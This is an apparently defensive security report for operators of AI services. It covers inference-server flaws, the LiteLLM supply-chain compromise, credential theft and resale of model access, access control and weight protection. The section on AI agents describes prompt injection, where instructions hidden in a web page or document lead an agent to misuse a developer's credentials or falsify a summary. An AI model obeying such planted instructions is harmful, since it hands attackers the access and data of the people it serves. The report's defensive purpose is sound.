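Developers had copied the fault along with useful code. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both projects. Meta replaced pickle with a safer format, Modular also changed its format, vLLM moved users to a new engine, and NVIDIA added a check on who had sent each message. But when Oligo published its findings in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had none. An operator that patches one product therefore needs to check related products in its inventory, since the same fault may have a different CVE number in each, or none. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. It identified them by their opening message, so the count doesn't show how many had the pickle fault.

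Model files can also expose a server to attack. Some older ones use pickle, a format that can run code when loaded, so many operators now prefer formats that contain only data. The program that reads those files can still have bugs. A flaw in Ollama's model loader, CVE-2026-7482, let anyone who could reach the server read parts of its memory, including API keys and other users' conversations. NewMaxx reports that Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026 and that Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May. A company that installed routine updates in March was therefore protected from this flaw before it was disclosed.

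Servers that fetch addresses supplied by users create another risk. Many vision models accept a link to an image, which the inference server downloads. If the server will fetch any address, an outsider can use it to contact internal machines that he can't reach directly, an attack called server-side request forgery. LMDeploy was vulnerable (CVE-2026-33626) because its image loader did not check whether an address was internal, according to its maintainers' advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026). On a rented cloud machine, one internal address usually belongs to the metadata service, which issues temporary cloud credentials to programs on that machine. Sysdig notes that servers for vision models often have broad permissions, including access to stored models and training data.

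Inference servers also inherit flaws from the software that decodes images and video. The main fault behind CVE-2026-22778 was in a video decoder bundled with a library that vLLM uses. An attacker could send a link to a specially made video and run commands on the server, and an overly detailed error message in vLLM made this easier. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw Critical because the attacker needed neither a login nor any action by a user. But the flaw affected only servers running a video model, so a company serving a text model could reasonably update at its normal pace.

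The table lists the main flaws and their severity on the standard scale from 0 to 10. The Hacker News (2025) reported two published scores for Meta's flaw, and the version number for NVIDIA's fix comes from Cyberwarzone.

| Software | CVE | Severity | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, video models | CVE-2026-22778 | 9.8 | 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 |
| LMDeploy, vision models | CVE-2026-33626 | 7.5 | 0.12.2 and earlier | 0.12.3 |
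| Ollama | CVE-2026-7482 | 9.1 | Before 0.17.1 | 0.17.1 |
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | 6.3 or 9.3 | Those loading pickle messages | Safer message format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Critical | Those using the old V0 engine | V1 engine |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | 9.3 | Before 0.18.2 | 0.18.2 |

These scores are a poor guide to which flaw attackers will use first. LMDeploy's flaw has one of the lowest scores here, yet Sysdig had already recorded an attack on it when it wrote its account. At that time, the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. Vulnerability databases also add the same flaw at different times. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the official record, dates from 2 February or earlier, while the entry in the Python advisory database dates from 29 June. A scanner that used only the Python database would have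 missed this critical flaw for almost five months.

### Separating networks and limiting outbound connections

Some flaws will remain, so the operator tries to limit where an intruder can go next. It puts the inference servers on a separate network that accepts requests from the gateway and little else. These servers should have no route to the hospital's patient database. They don't need one, because the application has already fetched the passages and attached them to the question. Notebooks should be on another network, since data scientists constantly install new packages in them.

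Outbound network traffic, or egress, also needs rules, because most firewalls examine incoming connections closely but let programs inside connect to almost anything. A destination allowlist blocks every outbound connection except those to listed destinations. Sysdig recommends letting inference servers reach only the storage that holds their models and the service that collects their logs. A gateway's allowlist also needs to include the addresses of its model providers. These lists are short and seldom change, so they take less work to maintain than one for office computers.

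Workers that download documents or images from the open web can't use such a list. The operator can move the downloading to a small separate service that holds no credentials and refuses internal addresses. This service should check the IP address it is about to contact as well as the name in the link, because an attacker can register an ordinary-looking domain name that points to an internal machine.

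Cloud customers can also protect the metadata service. Amazon's newer version issues credentials only to a program that has first obtained a session token, which takes a kind of request that LMDeploy's image loader could not make. Sysdig considers requiring this version the most worthwhile control against such flaws. It protects only the cloud credentials, not other internal services the server can reach. In the attack Sysdig recorded, the intruder also looked for databases on the inference server's own machine. Traffic within a machine usually doesn't pass through the network firewall, so those databases need passwords even if no other machine can connect to them.

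An intruder can still send data to any destination the allowlist permits. If it permits a whole cloud storage service, the intruder can send data to their own account there, so the rule should permit only the company's account where the cloud provider allows this. Limiting the volume of outbound data also helps, mainly for operators that keep their model weights secret.

### How quickly attacks follow an advisory

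GitHub listed the advisory for the LMDeploy flaw on its main page at 15:04 UTC on 21 April 2026, and one of Sysdig's decoy servers recorded an attack 12 hours and 31 minutes later. Sysdig knew of no public attack code at the time. It thinks the advisory gave an attacker enough to work from, because it identified the faulty function and the missing check. Sysdig expects language models to make turning an advisory into an attack faster.

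If a company patches once a week and advisories appear at random times, the wait until the next patch day is equally likely to be any length between 0 and 168 hours. The chance of waiting 13 hours or less is 13/168, or about 8 per cent. For the other 92 per cent of advisories, the server is still vulnerable when an attacker as fast as this one arrives. Averaged over all advisories, it stays vulnerable for about three days after that.

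| Patching schedule | Patched within 13 hours | Average time vulnerable after the first 13 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 2% | 14 days |
| Weekly | 8% | 3 days |
| Daily | 54% | 2.5 hours |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that a patch takes no time to test and install. If testing takes five hours, a company with a daily patching slot will finish in time only if the slot comes within eight hours of the advisory, which happens a third of the time. A team that works nine to five on weekdays would also have no working time in the 13 hours after 38 per cent of advisories. GitHub listed the LMDeploy flaw just after four on a Tuesday afternoon, London time, and the attack came before five the next morning.

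One attack on a decoy doesn't establish how fast attackers usually move, and they ignore many flaws altogether. The 13 hours are also counted from the advisory's appearance on GitHub's main page, but LMDeploy's maintainers had posted it in their own repository about three days earlier, on 18 April. A company that followed the repository would have had 84 hours to patch before the recorded attack, and a weekly patch day would fall within that window half the time. Subscribing to the advisories of every project in the inventory could therefore help a great deal, and it takes almost no effort. But attackers can subscribe too, and Sysdig set up its LMDeploy decoy only after the advisory came out, so the company may have missed earlier attacks elsewhere.

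A weekly patch day is fine for most updates, but an operator with public AI services also needs an emergency procedure, with someone on call who has the authority to patch or disconnect a server at night. The procedure should apply when the vulnerable feature is switched on and outsiders can reach it, directly or through an application. Disabling the feature is often quicker than upgrading. For example, LMDeploy users could turn off vision models, or have a proxy remove image links from requests, while they tested the new version.

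The network controls work even when no staff are on duty, and they don't require anyone to know about the flaw beforehand. The attacker could not directly reach a private LMDeploy server, and on a public one the newer metadata service would have blocked his request for credentials. The operator therefore gains more from setting up these controls than from trying to cut a daily patching cycle to a few hours.

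### The LiteLLM package compromise

The criminal group TeamPCP reached LiteLLM's users in March 2026 through Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run Trivy automatically whenever they build a program. Attackers stole an access token by exploiting a badly configured workflow in Trivy's code repository. About three weeks later, on 19 March, TeamPCP used the token to point 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's component for automated builds to malicious code (Akamai, 2026). A tag labels a particular version, and anyone with sufficient rights can move it to different code.

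LiteLLM's build system downloaded the Trivy scanner without specifying an exact version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explained that all steps of the build shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing the software. They believe the compromised scanner read those credentials while it ran. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed by version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Neither had a matching release in LiteLLM's code repository.

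Version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code when a program loaded the gateway part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started, so installing the package could be enough to expose a machine's secrets. The code collected SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and environment variables, where many companies keep their keys for model providers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. If it found a suitable Kubernetes token, it also copied the whole cluster's secrets and tried to install a back door on every machine in the cluster, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

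FutureSearch, an AI research company, noticed the attack by luck when a bug made the malicious code start copies of itself until one of the company's machines crashed. The machine had installed the package indirectly, through a code editor plugin. PyPI received 13 reports from users and quarantined the package.

Accounts differ on how long this took. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. These counts average roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so most of the difference between them comes from the length of the period. A company checking its own records should use the longest period, and LiteLLM tells users to check everything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. Download counts don't show how many companies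 lost secrets, since one automated build system may install the same package hundreds of times.

The larger figures from August need even more caution. The security firm CloudSEK linked the attack to more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build pipelines. But The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) reports that CloudSEK worked from about 434,000 files captured by the attackers, so the pipeline figure looks more like a count of files. CloudSEK also warned that its figures describe possible exposure and do not prove that each organisation was compromised. Another firm, SOCRadar, thinks most of the organisations were affected earlier, probably through Trivy, according to an update to SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Corgea (2026) cites a separate analysis by StepSecurity,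 which counted 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations between 19 and 24 March. The evidence supports the claim that TeamPCP stole a large number of credentials, but not that LiteLLM alone was the cause.

### Pinned versions, signatures and delays

Pinning a package, which means naming the exact version to install, would have protected most of LiteLLM's users. It did protect those who ran the official container image, which used pinned versions. But FutureSearch found that 88 per cent of the packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions, and PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version.

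Pinning a package by version number alone is weak protection, because an attacker may be able to change what the number refers to, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's tags. A lock file is stronger because it records a fingerprint of every package, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects any file whose fingerprint differs. PyPI has since made pinning without fingerprints safer. According to a July announcement quoted by Willison (2026), it now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, so someone with a stolen publishing key can no longer add a malicious file to an old, trusted version.

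Signatures would have helped less than is sometimes claimed. FutureSearch argues that PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature would have prevented the attack. The feature replaces permanent publishing keys with short-lived ones issued to a particular build workflow, and produces signed records that let users check where a release came from. The malicious versions came from outside LiteLLM's normal workflow, so a user who required such a record could have rejected them. But LiteLLM built its software on CircleCI, which PyPI does not list as supporting the feature, so it would have had to move its releases first. The compromised scanner was also already running inside the build system. Without separate environments for scanning and publishing, it might have altered the software before the legitimate workflow signed it, and the signature would then have confirmed who released the package without showing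 that it was unsafe. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishers, begun to separate its build steps and started signing its container images.

A simpler defence is to wait before installing new releases. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown: the installer ignores any release less than, say, three days old. That would have blocked both LiteLLM versions and a poisoned telnyx release from the same campaign, which was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. If every company waited, ordinary users would report fewer problems, but security researchers scan new packages anyway. The LiteLLM case suggests that the wait shouldn't be too short, because the malicious code might have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug that crashed FutureSearch's machine.

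Operators can also stage an update, installing it first on a test machine, then on one production server, then on the rest. This helps against credential theft only if the test machine holds no real credentials. If the company had first tested version 1.82.8 on a developer's laptop that held cloud keys, the keys would have been stolen before anyone looked at the test results.

### Fast patches and poisoned updates

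A three-day cooldown would also have delayed the LMDeploy fix until long after the first attack. However, operators can recognise an urgent fix by its advisory, which names the flaw and the corrected version, whereas the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared without any explanation. PyPI therefore recommends combining cooldowns with a vulnerability scanner. Two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, let security updates skip the wait by default.

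Routine updates can wait several days, and urgent ones can go through a faster check. For these, the operator confirms that the corrected version has a matching release in the project's repository and that a second source, such as the CVE record, names the same version. The operator then installs that exact version on a machine without secrets and watches for unexpected outbound connections. The second source matters because attackers who control a maintainer's accounts could publish a false advisory. During the LiteLLM attack, someone using the owner's account closed the public report of the problem, and hundreds of automated accounts flooded the discussion with spam.

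Even an urgent update can usually wait a few hours. By PyPI's figures, both poisoned packages were gone in less than four hours, while the recorded LMDeploy attack came after more than twelve. An operator who spent six hours on checks would have avoided all three. Three cases are far too few to support a general rule, and other attackers may be faster or better hidden. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw that the operator can't block any other way, the operator should patch at once or disconnect the server.

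Destination allowlists make the choice less risky because they help in both cases. The LiteLLM packages sent stolen data to two web addresses, neither of which belonged to LiteLLM or a model provider, so a gateway limited to its providers' addresses could not have sent its secrets there. Many of the affected machines were build servers. Companies often let these servers contact any address, even though they hold the credentials for publishing and deploying everything else.

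## Controlling access for people, programs and customers

The LiteLLM attackers stole credentials from many machines at once, and the damage each credential could do depended on its permissions. An operator sets permissions for staff, programs and customers, and the same controls don't suit all three. An engineer can carry a hardware key and wait for a colleague's approval, but a program may need a credential at night, when nobody is there to help. A customer is usually someone the operator doesn't know, who pays to use a small part of the system.

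### Staff accounts

Many intrusions start with a fake login page that collects an employee's password and the one-time code that goes with it. Phishing-resistant login prevents this by using a passkey or a hardware security key, which signs a message that includes the address of the website. A signature made for a fake site is useless on the real one. The NSA and its partners recommend this kind of login, and some AI companies have begun to insist on it. In April 2026, OpenAI told members of its programme for security professionals to switch to passkeys or physical keys, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*

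A passkey protects only the login. Afterwards the browser keeps a session token so that the user doesn't have to log in again, and anyone who copies the token can skip the login. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) examined data from 5,871 infected computers, which appeared on Telegram in August 2026, and found thousands of unexpired session tokens for large technology and AI companies. This shows that companies need to protect sessions too, although one collection of stolen data doesn't show how common the theft is, and Kirk works for Okta, which sells tools for detecting stolen sessions. Companies can make administrators' sessions expire within an hour or so, and immediately end all of a person's sessions if a token appears on an unfamiliar machine.

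Administrators should have one account for administrative work and another for email and browsing. The NSA guidance also recommends a privileged access workstation, a locked-down computer that administrators use only for administrative work. Malware from an email attachment then infects a machine that has no administrator's token to steal.

Even administrators' accounts don't need special rights most of the time. When an engineer needs to change the inference cluster, she requests the relevant role and gives a reason. The system grants her the role for, say, two hours, then removes it automatically. If she does this twice a week, she holds the role for 4 of the week's 168 hours, or about 2 per cent. A thief who copies her session at a random moment probably can't use it to change anything important. He could still request the role himself, so the most powerful roles also need a colleague's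 approval.

The agencies advise this kind of two-person control for access to model weights. A company without weights can use it for exporting the retrieval database, creating provider keys, raising spending limits, switching off logs and changing the list of approvers. The approver needs to see the exact change, because a label such as "maintenance" doesn't show what will be done. The system should then carry out only the approved change, so that the requester can't alter it afterwards. Two-person control stops one dishonest or deceived employee, but not two who work together. It also fails when there are too many requests, because a person who receives fifty a day will soon approve them without reading them.

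When someone leaves, companies often forget to revoke some of their access. Open sessions, API keys and code-hosting tokens may keep working after the main account is disabled. The company needs a list of the credentials each person created, and should transfer or cancel them on the person's last day. Contractors are easier to miss because they may not appear in the staff register. The company can set an end date on their accounts from the start, so that access ends unless a named employee extends it.

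### Credentials for programs

Suppose the hospital's inference server needs to read its model file from cloud storage. Traditionally, someone would create a cloud key and copy it into the server's settings, where it may stay for years. With workload identity, the orchestration layer gives the server a signed token identifying the program. The server sends this token to the cloud's credential service, which checks the signature, looks up the program's permissions and returns a credential that expires, typically within hours. Because the server repeats this exchange whenever it needs a new credential, there is no permanent key that someone could leave in a code repository.

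An intruder who controls the server can make the same exchange, so each service needs its own narrow role. The hospital's inference server might be allowed only to read one model folder and write to one log. The worker that converts uploaded documents might be allowed only to read uploads and write to the retrieval database. If they shared a role, a malicious document that took over the worker would also give its author access to the model.

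Some secrets remain, such as database passwords and the keys for many model providers. Developers often put them in environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. This is convenient, but the program normally passes the variables on to any other program it starts, and error reports sometimes include them. An intruder who can run a command inside the program can also read them all at once, as happened in the LiteLLM gateway intrusion that Microsoft investigated.

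Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store, which encrypts each secret, releases it only to approved identities and records each release. The gateway still has to obtain the keys to use them, so an intruder who fully controls the gateway can obtain them too. But other programs on the machine can't obtain the keys, the record shows which ones the intruder may have taken, and staff can replace a key in one place.

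Developers' laptops also need protection. Recent credential-stealing malware searches for AI tools' settings files, which often contain paid API keys in plain text, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese account of Google's September 2026 report. Dan Moore of the identity company FusionAuth told IT Brew that short-lived credentials should replace such static keys, and that each credential should work only for the model its user needs.

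### Shared provider keys and virtual keys

Keeping every provider's key in one gateway is risky, and the gateway's master key adds to the risk because its holder can create new virtual keys and remove the limits on existing ones. But without a gateway, each team would need its own access to the providers, and copies of the same key would end up in dozens of applications. A gateway replaces these poorly guarded copies with one important machine, which is an improvement only if the company guards that machine well. Microsoft advises running the gateway under a dedicated service account that can read only the database objects it needs.

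| | One shared provider key | A virtual key for each team |
|---|---|---|
| Where a thief can use it | Anywhere, unless the provider restricts it | Only through the gateway |
| What spending records show | One total for all teams | Spending by key, user and team |
| Limit on the loss | The provider account's limit, if it has one | The team's budget and request limit |
| Effect of cancelling it | Every team stops until it has a new key | One team stops |
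| If an intruder controls the gateway | He can take the provider key | He can take the provider keys behind all the virtual keys |

Suppose the insurer's claims team has a virtual key with a limit of $200 a day. A thief copies it, and the company notices after three days. The thief can spend at most 3 × $200 = $600, less whatever the team spends. If he uses up the day's budget on the first morning, the claims handlers will complain and the company will find the theft sooner.

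Without a spending cap, a stolen API key can cost its owner as much as the thief can use. Three developers in Mexico normally paid Google about $180 a month for AI services. They say someone used their compromised key to run up $82,314 in two days in February 2026. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that Google held customers responsible for securing their credentials and, according to the developers, offered no adjustment. A limit of $200 a day, about 33 times their usual spending, would have kept the two-day loss to $400.

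The $600 figure depends on when the budget resets. If it resets at midnight and the theft begins at noon on Monday, the thief can use four daily budgets, or $800, by noon on Thursday. The figure also depends on the limit working. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that a gateway with an overall budget but no connected database will log one warning at startup and then keep serving requests past the limit. Staff can test the limit by giving a test key a budget of a few cents and checking that the gateway eventually rejects its requests.

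A thief who obtains the provider's key can bypass the gateway and its limits. Kirk recommends restricting provider keys to known network addresses, so that the insurer's key works only from its gateway. The provider account should also have its own spending limit, though that limit may be slow to take effect. Google's project caps take about ten minutes to stop spending, and customers pay for anything spent in the meantime, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.

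The thief who made 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing nearly a million dollars, was spending about $2,000 a minute, so he could have exceeded a cap by $20,000 in the ten minutes before it took effect. His calls cost about $2 each, so a limit of 20 calls a minute would have kept the overrun to $400. A user's complaint on Google's developer forum, *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, describes a €600 limit and a bill of €1,006.55. Nobody has confirmed the account, but an overrun of that size is quite possible with a delayed cap.

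### Customers

A company might sell a records assistant to twenty hospitals. Each hospital is a tenant, a customer whose data the company has to keep separate from other customers' data on shared machines. The application should identify each user's hospital from the verified login. If it relies on a hospital name sent by the browser, a user can change the name and read another hospital's records. The database should also limit each user to their own hospital's records, so that one forgotten filter in the application doesn't expose other patients' data.

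Inference servers can also leak information between customers through caching. Many servers store the processed opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. If customers share this cache, one can infer from an unusually fast reply that another recently sent the same text. The company can keep a separate cache for each customer, though this slows some replies. It can also give its most sensitive customers separate servers, which cost more because expensive accelerators may sit idle.

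Limits on each customer's use protect the service from stolen keys and careless programs. The company should limit tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure use, as well as requests, because a request with a long document attached may cost hundreds of times as much as a short question. A public chatbot needs a limit for each visitor and another for the whole service. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), Pillar Security's own account of its decoy study, lists chatbots without a login or request limits among the systems attackers exploit.

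Some customers are fraudulent from the start. Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up for an AI video company's free trials, from 251 network addresses. That is about 14 a day from each address, so a strict limit on sign-ups per address would have blocked most of them. But attackers can spread their attempts over more addresses, and a strict limit may also block students at a university who share an address. Okta says it hasn't yet seen passkeys used in sign-up fraud, though it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

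When a key leaks, the company has to revoke it, but access may continue for longer than expected. To save time, a gateway may reuse an earlier check of the key for several minutes, and a long job that has already started may keep running. The company can measure the delay by revoking a test key and trying it every few seconds. The NSA guidance also calls for a way to block a suspicious user immediately and, in a major incident, to disconnect all incoming traffic.

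### The trade in stolen model access

Keys for AI models leak from public code, infected computers and badly configured cloud accounts. Attackers also trick some owners into handing them over. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 ran a fake sign-up portal for a community of AI users and persuaded visitors to paste in data containing an active access token, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026). The token let the group in without a password or a second login step.

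Dealers first check which stolen keys work. Google's researchers found one group doing this with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. The dealers then load the working keys into a reverse proxy, a server that uses them to pass customers' requests to the model provider. Customers pay the dealer and never see the keys. Silver.inc, the marketplace in the Pillar study, offered models from more than 30 providers and accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency. Some sellers promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article.

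Discounts reach 97 per cent in Google's survey of underground markets. A low price doesn't prove theft, however, because some services use free credits instead of stolen keys, as Kirk found. One, called Poison Claude, collected $100 bonus credits from Amazon and had nearly 900 active users. Jet Night's low price is therefore weak evidence on its own for Google's inference that it must rely on stolen keys. Google also linked Jet Night to the supplier behind the million-dollar bill, which is stronger evidence.

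Sysdig's estimates from 2024 are now historical. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, the Sysdig post that introduced the term, calculated how much a thief could spend on Anthropic's Claude 2 at the cloud provider's maximum rate. He assumed 500,000 tokens a minute, an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, and continuous use in four regions:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day.

Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the possible loss at over $100,000 a day. These estimates of possible losses were based on the models, prices and quotas of the time.

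Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports the newest figures, from research Google and Mandiant published in November 2026, which found bills of more than $100,000 for a single day and up to $1 million in total. Mandiant's clients are companies with incidents serious enough to need outside help, so the typical loss is probably much smaller. Kirk describes a software architect who received an unauthorised $25,000 bill in April. CrowdStrike's figure of a 171 per cent rise in cloud-focused crime, reported by Business Standard, also covers cryptocurrency mining and credential theft, so it doesn't measure this trade alone.

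Large bills may also be uncommon because careful dealers avoid them. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a proxy that held 55 keys for DeepSeek's models and could spread its customers' use across them. If those customers used $1,000 of access a day, each victim would lose about $18 a day. A $200 limit would never take effect, and the victim might not notice for months. Restricting keys to known addresses works better against this kind of theft.

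Model providers can sue people who resell stolen access. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, accusing them of using customer credentials found in public sources to enter AI accounts, altering the services to bypass safeguards and reselling access. Users of the scheme made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

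Microsoft presents the case as a strong deterrent, and members of the group began to blame one another after the seizure. Others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. But according to ITmedia, Google reported in September 2026 that the numbers of buyers and sellers in the wider trade had risen sharply and that the average price of an AI account had more than doubled that year. The lawsuit may have damaged one network, but a company can't rely on such cases to protect its own keys.

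### AI agents that hold credentials

The NSA's 2024 guidance distinguishes between users and administrators, and an AI agent fits neither category well. It acts for a person, but it works much faster than one and may follow instructions hidden in a document it reads. An agent that inherits a developer's login can do everything the developer can, and its actions appear in the logs as the developer's. If the developer is an administrator, an attacker could in effect gain administrator rights by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads.

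Each agent therefore needs its own identity, with an owner and an expiry date. When it works for someone, it should have only the permissions that both that person and the agent's role have. Suppose a doctor at the hospital can read and change her patients' records, while the summarising agent's role allows only reading. When working for her, the agent can read her patients' records but can't change them or open other patients' records. The access log should name both the doctor and the agent.

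Agents should not be able to create credentials, widen their own permissions or approve their own requests. If an engineer's agent needs to change the cluster, the engineer can approve that particular change in a separate window that the agent can't operate. The operator can also route the agent's requests through a small proxy that checks each one and adds the key before sending it on, so the agent has no key to reveal. This matters because agents have stolen credentials at Hugging Face.

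Tools need the same controls. An MCP server that connects agents to a database often has its own database password, so an agent with few permissions may gain many more through the server. The server should check which agent is making each query and for whom, and apply their permissions to it. Attackers are looking for servers without these checks. Cohen and Fogel found that by late January 2026, a separate campaign searching for MCP servers accounted for 60 per cent of the attack traffic reaching their decoys.

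An agent with narrow permissions can still make bad decisions. A hidden instruction could cause the hospital's agent to put false information in a summary, and an agent with permission to send email could send a patient's details to the wrong person. Operators have to decide which actions need human confirmation, and people who confirm hundreds of them will become careless, as approvers do.

### The costs of strict control

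Strict access control can stop legitimate work. If the only approver is asleep when the hospital's assistant fails, doctors may wait for hours. The hospital can appoint approvers for every shift and grant low-risk roles automatically, recording each grant for later review. It should also measure how long staff wait for access, because engineers who wait too long tend to share accounts, copy keys into private files or ask for permanent roles. These workarounds remove the protection that approval was meant to provide.

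Emergency access is for cases where the normal process has failed, for example because the login service is down. The hospital might create two emergency accounts that don't depend on that service and keep their hardware keys in separate safes. Any use of the accounts should alert the security team at once, and someone should review every action the next day. Staff also need to test the accounts, perhaps every three months, to find problems such as an expired key before an emergency.

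Spending limits can cause outages too. When a cap takes effect in Google Cloud's new budget system, the service stays blocked until someone lifts the cap by hand, according to IT Brief UK. An attacker with a stolen key could therefore shut down a service by using up its budget. Google sends warnings at 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the limit, which gives staff time to act if spending rises slowly. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* reports Google's advice that security and finance staff should both review billing data. The hospital might give its clinical assistant a separate, higher limit that an on-call manager can raise, and set a low limit at which experiments stop automatically.

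Mistakes in the rules have similar effects. LiteLLM briefly applied each user's personal budget to the keys they used for their teams. People who exceeded their personal budgets lost access to their team's keys, even when the team had money left, and to most of the administration panel. LiteLLM reversed the change in version 1.94.1. Operators can reduce this risk by first running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked.

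### Signs that access control is failing

Most of these problems show up in a monthly comparison of accounts, keys and permissions with the staff register and recent logs.

| Sign | What it may mean | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A privileged account has been inactive for months | A leaver's account, or a role nobody needs | Disable it, and delete it later if nothing breaks |
| A key has no owner | Nobody will notice its theft or replace it | Find the program that uses it and assign an owner |
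| Several services use one key | A theft from one affects them all | Give each service its own identity |
| A program never uses most of its permissions | Someone copied a broad role to save time | Remove the unused permissions |
| Staff use the emergency account every week | The normal process is too slow | Fix the process and restrict the account again |
| One person approves nearly everything within seconds | Approval has become a formality | Reduce the number of requests and add approvers |
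| New keys or service accounts appear without a request | An intruder may be keeping a way back in | Treat it as a possible intrusion |

An intruder's account may be hard to spot. In one of Google's cases, the attacker disguised a back-door account as an internal tool for reducing bills. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that another attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around request limits. A monthly review could miss such accounts. The company should therefore allow very few people and programs to create accounts, and send an alert whenever one of them does.

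## Protecting model weights from theft and tampering

An intruder who takes over an inference server can read the model weights, because accelerators have no practical way to calculate with encrypted ones. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte each, which fits on a server with eight current accelerators. A laboratory that needs 100 such servers to meet demand therefore has 100 readable copies constantly in use. It needs these copies, but it can limit how many others it keeps, make the weights hard to reach from outside the program that runs the model, and restrict how fast data can leave the servers.

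### Storage, keys and hosts

Copies of a model's weights accumulate quickly because training saves a new version every few hours, engineers copy one to test a change, and backup systems duplicate all of these files. The laboratory therefore makes every server load its weights from one central store and sets an expiry date on any other copy. The NSA and its partners advise isolating such a store in a protected vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network.

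Encryption protects stored copies of the weights, so a thief who takes a backup disk cannot use them without the key. The laboratory encrypts the weight file with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key inside a hardware security module, a device that uses keys internally and does not release them. When an inference server starts, it sends its workload identity and the encrypted data key to the module's key service. If the service confirms that this program may run this model, the module decrypts the data key and returns it. The module handles only a few dozen bytes each time, so it can serve many machines.

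This also makes deletion easier. If the laboratory destroys the keys for an old model, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including copies nobody remembered.

Encryption doesn't protect the weights from people who are allowed to decrypt them, so most staff get only an interface that runs the model and has no command for reading the weight file. For researchers who need to see the model's internal values, the interface can provide selected measurements while blocking bulk requests. The NSA guidance recommends giving customers only the output their task requires, because detailed output, such as the probability of every possible next word, helps outsiders work out what a model contains.

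An administrator who controls the server's operating system can bypass the interface and read the program's memory. To guard against this, the laboratory removes remote logins and debugging tools, allows only approved programs to start, and makes changes through a reviewed deployment process. Crash reports are an easily overlooked risk because many systems save a program's memory to disk when it fails, which on an inference server can create an unencrypted copy of the weights.

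### How long it takes to copy a model

At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a server's network connection, transferring one terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes. Few security teams could investigate an alert and stop the transfer in that time. At 1 megabyte per second, the same transfer takes about 11.6 days.

The laboratory's limit on outgoing data must be high enough to let customers' answers through. Suppose its service produces 10 billion tokens a day, at 4 bytes each. That is 40 gigabytes (GB) of legitimate text a day, or about 460 kilobytes (KB) a second on average. If the laboratory limited only the service's total output, a thief who used the whole allowance could copy the 1,000 GB of weights within 25 days.

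Separate limits for each server work much better than a single limit for the whole service. With the load spread over 100 servers, each one sends about 4.6 KB a second. A limit of 10 KB a second leaves room for busy hours, and a thief who controls one server would need more than three years to copy the weights. Under a single limit of 1 MB a second for the whole service, that thief could use all the capacity the other servers weren't using and finish in about three weeks. A thief who controls every server could still take a different part of the weights from each, so the laboratory should also monitor the total sent by all servers.

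Each path out of a machine also needs its own limit. Inference servers send logs and health measurements as well as answers, and a thief will use whichever connection has no limit. The weight store needs a faster path, because it has to send a terabyte to each server whenever the laboratory releases a new model, and each delivery would take 11.6 days at 1 MB a second. The laboratory can keep this path fast but open it only during a release and only to the inference servers. It should enforce all these limits on separate network equipment, since an intruder who controls a server could remove a limit set there.
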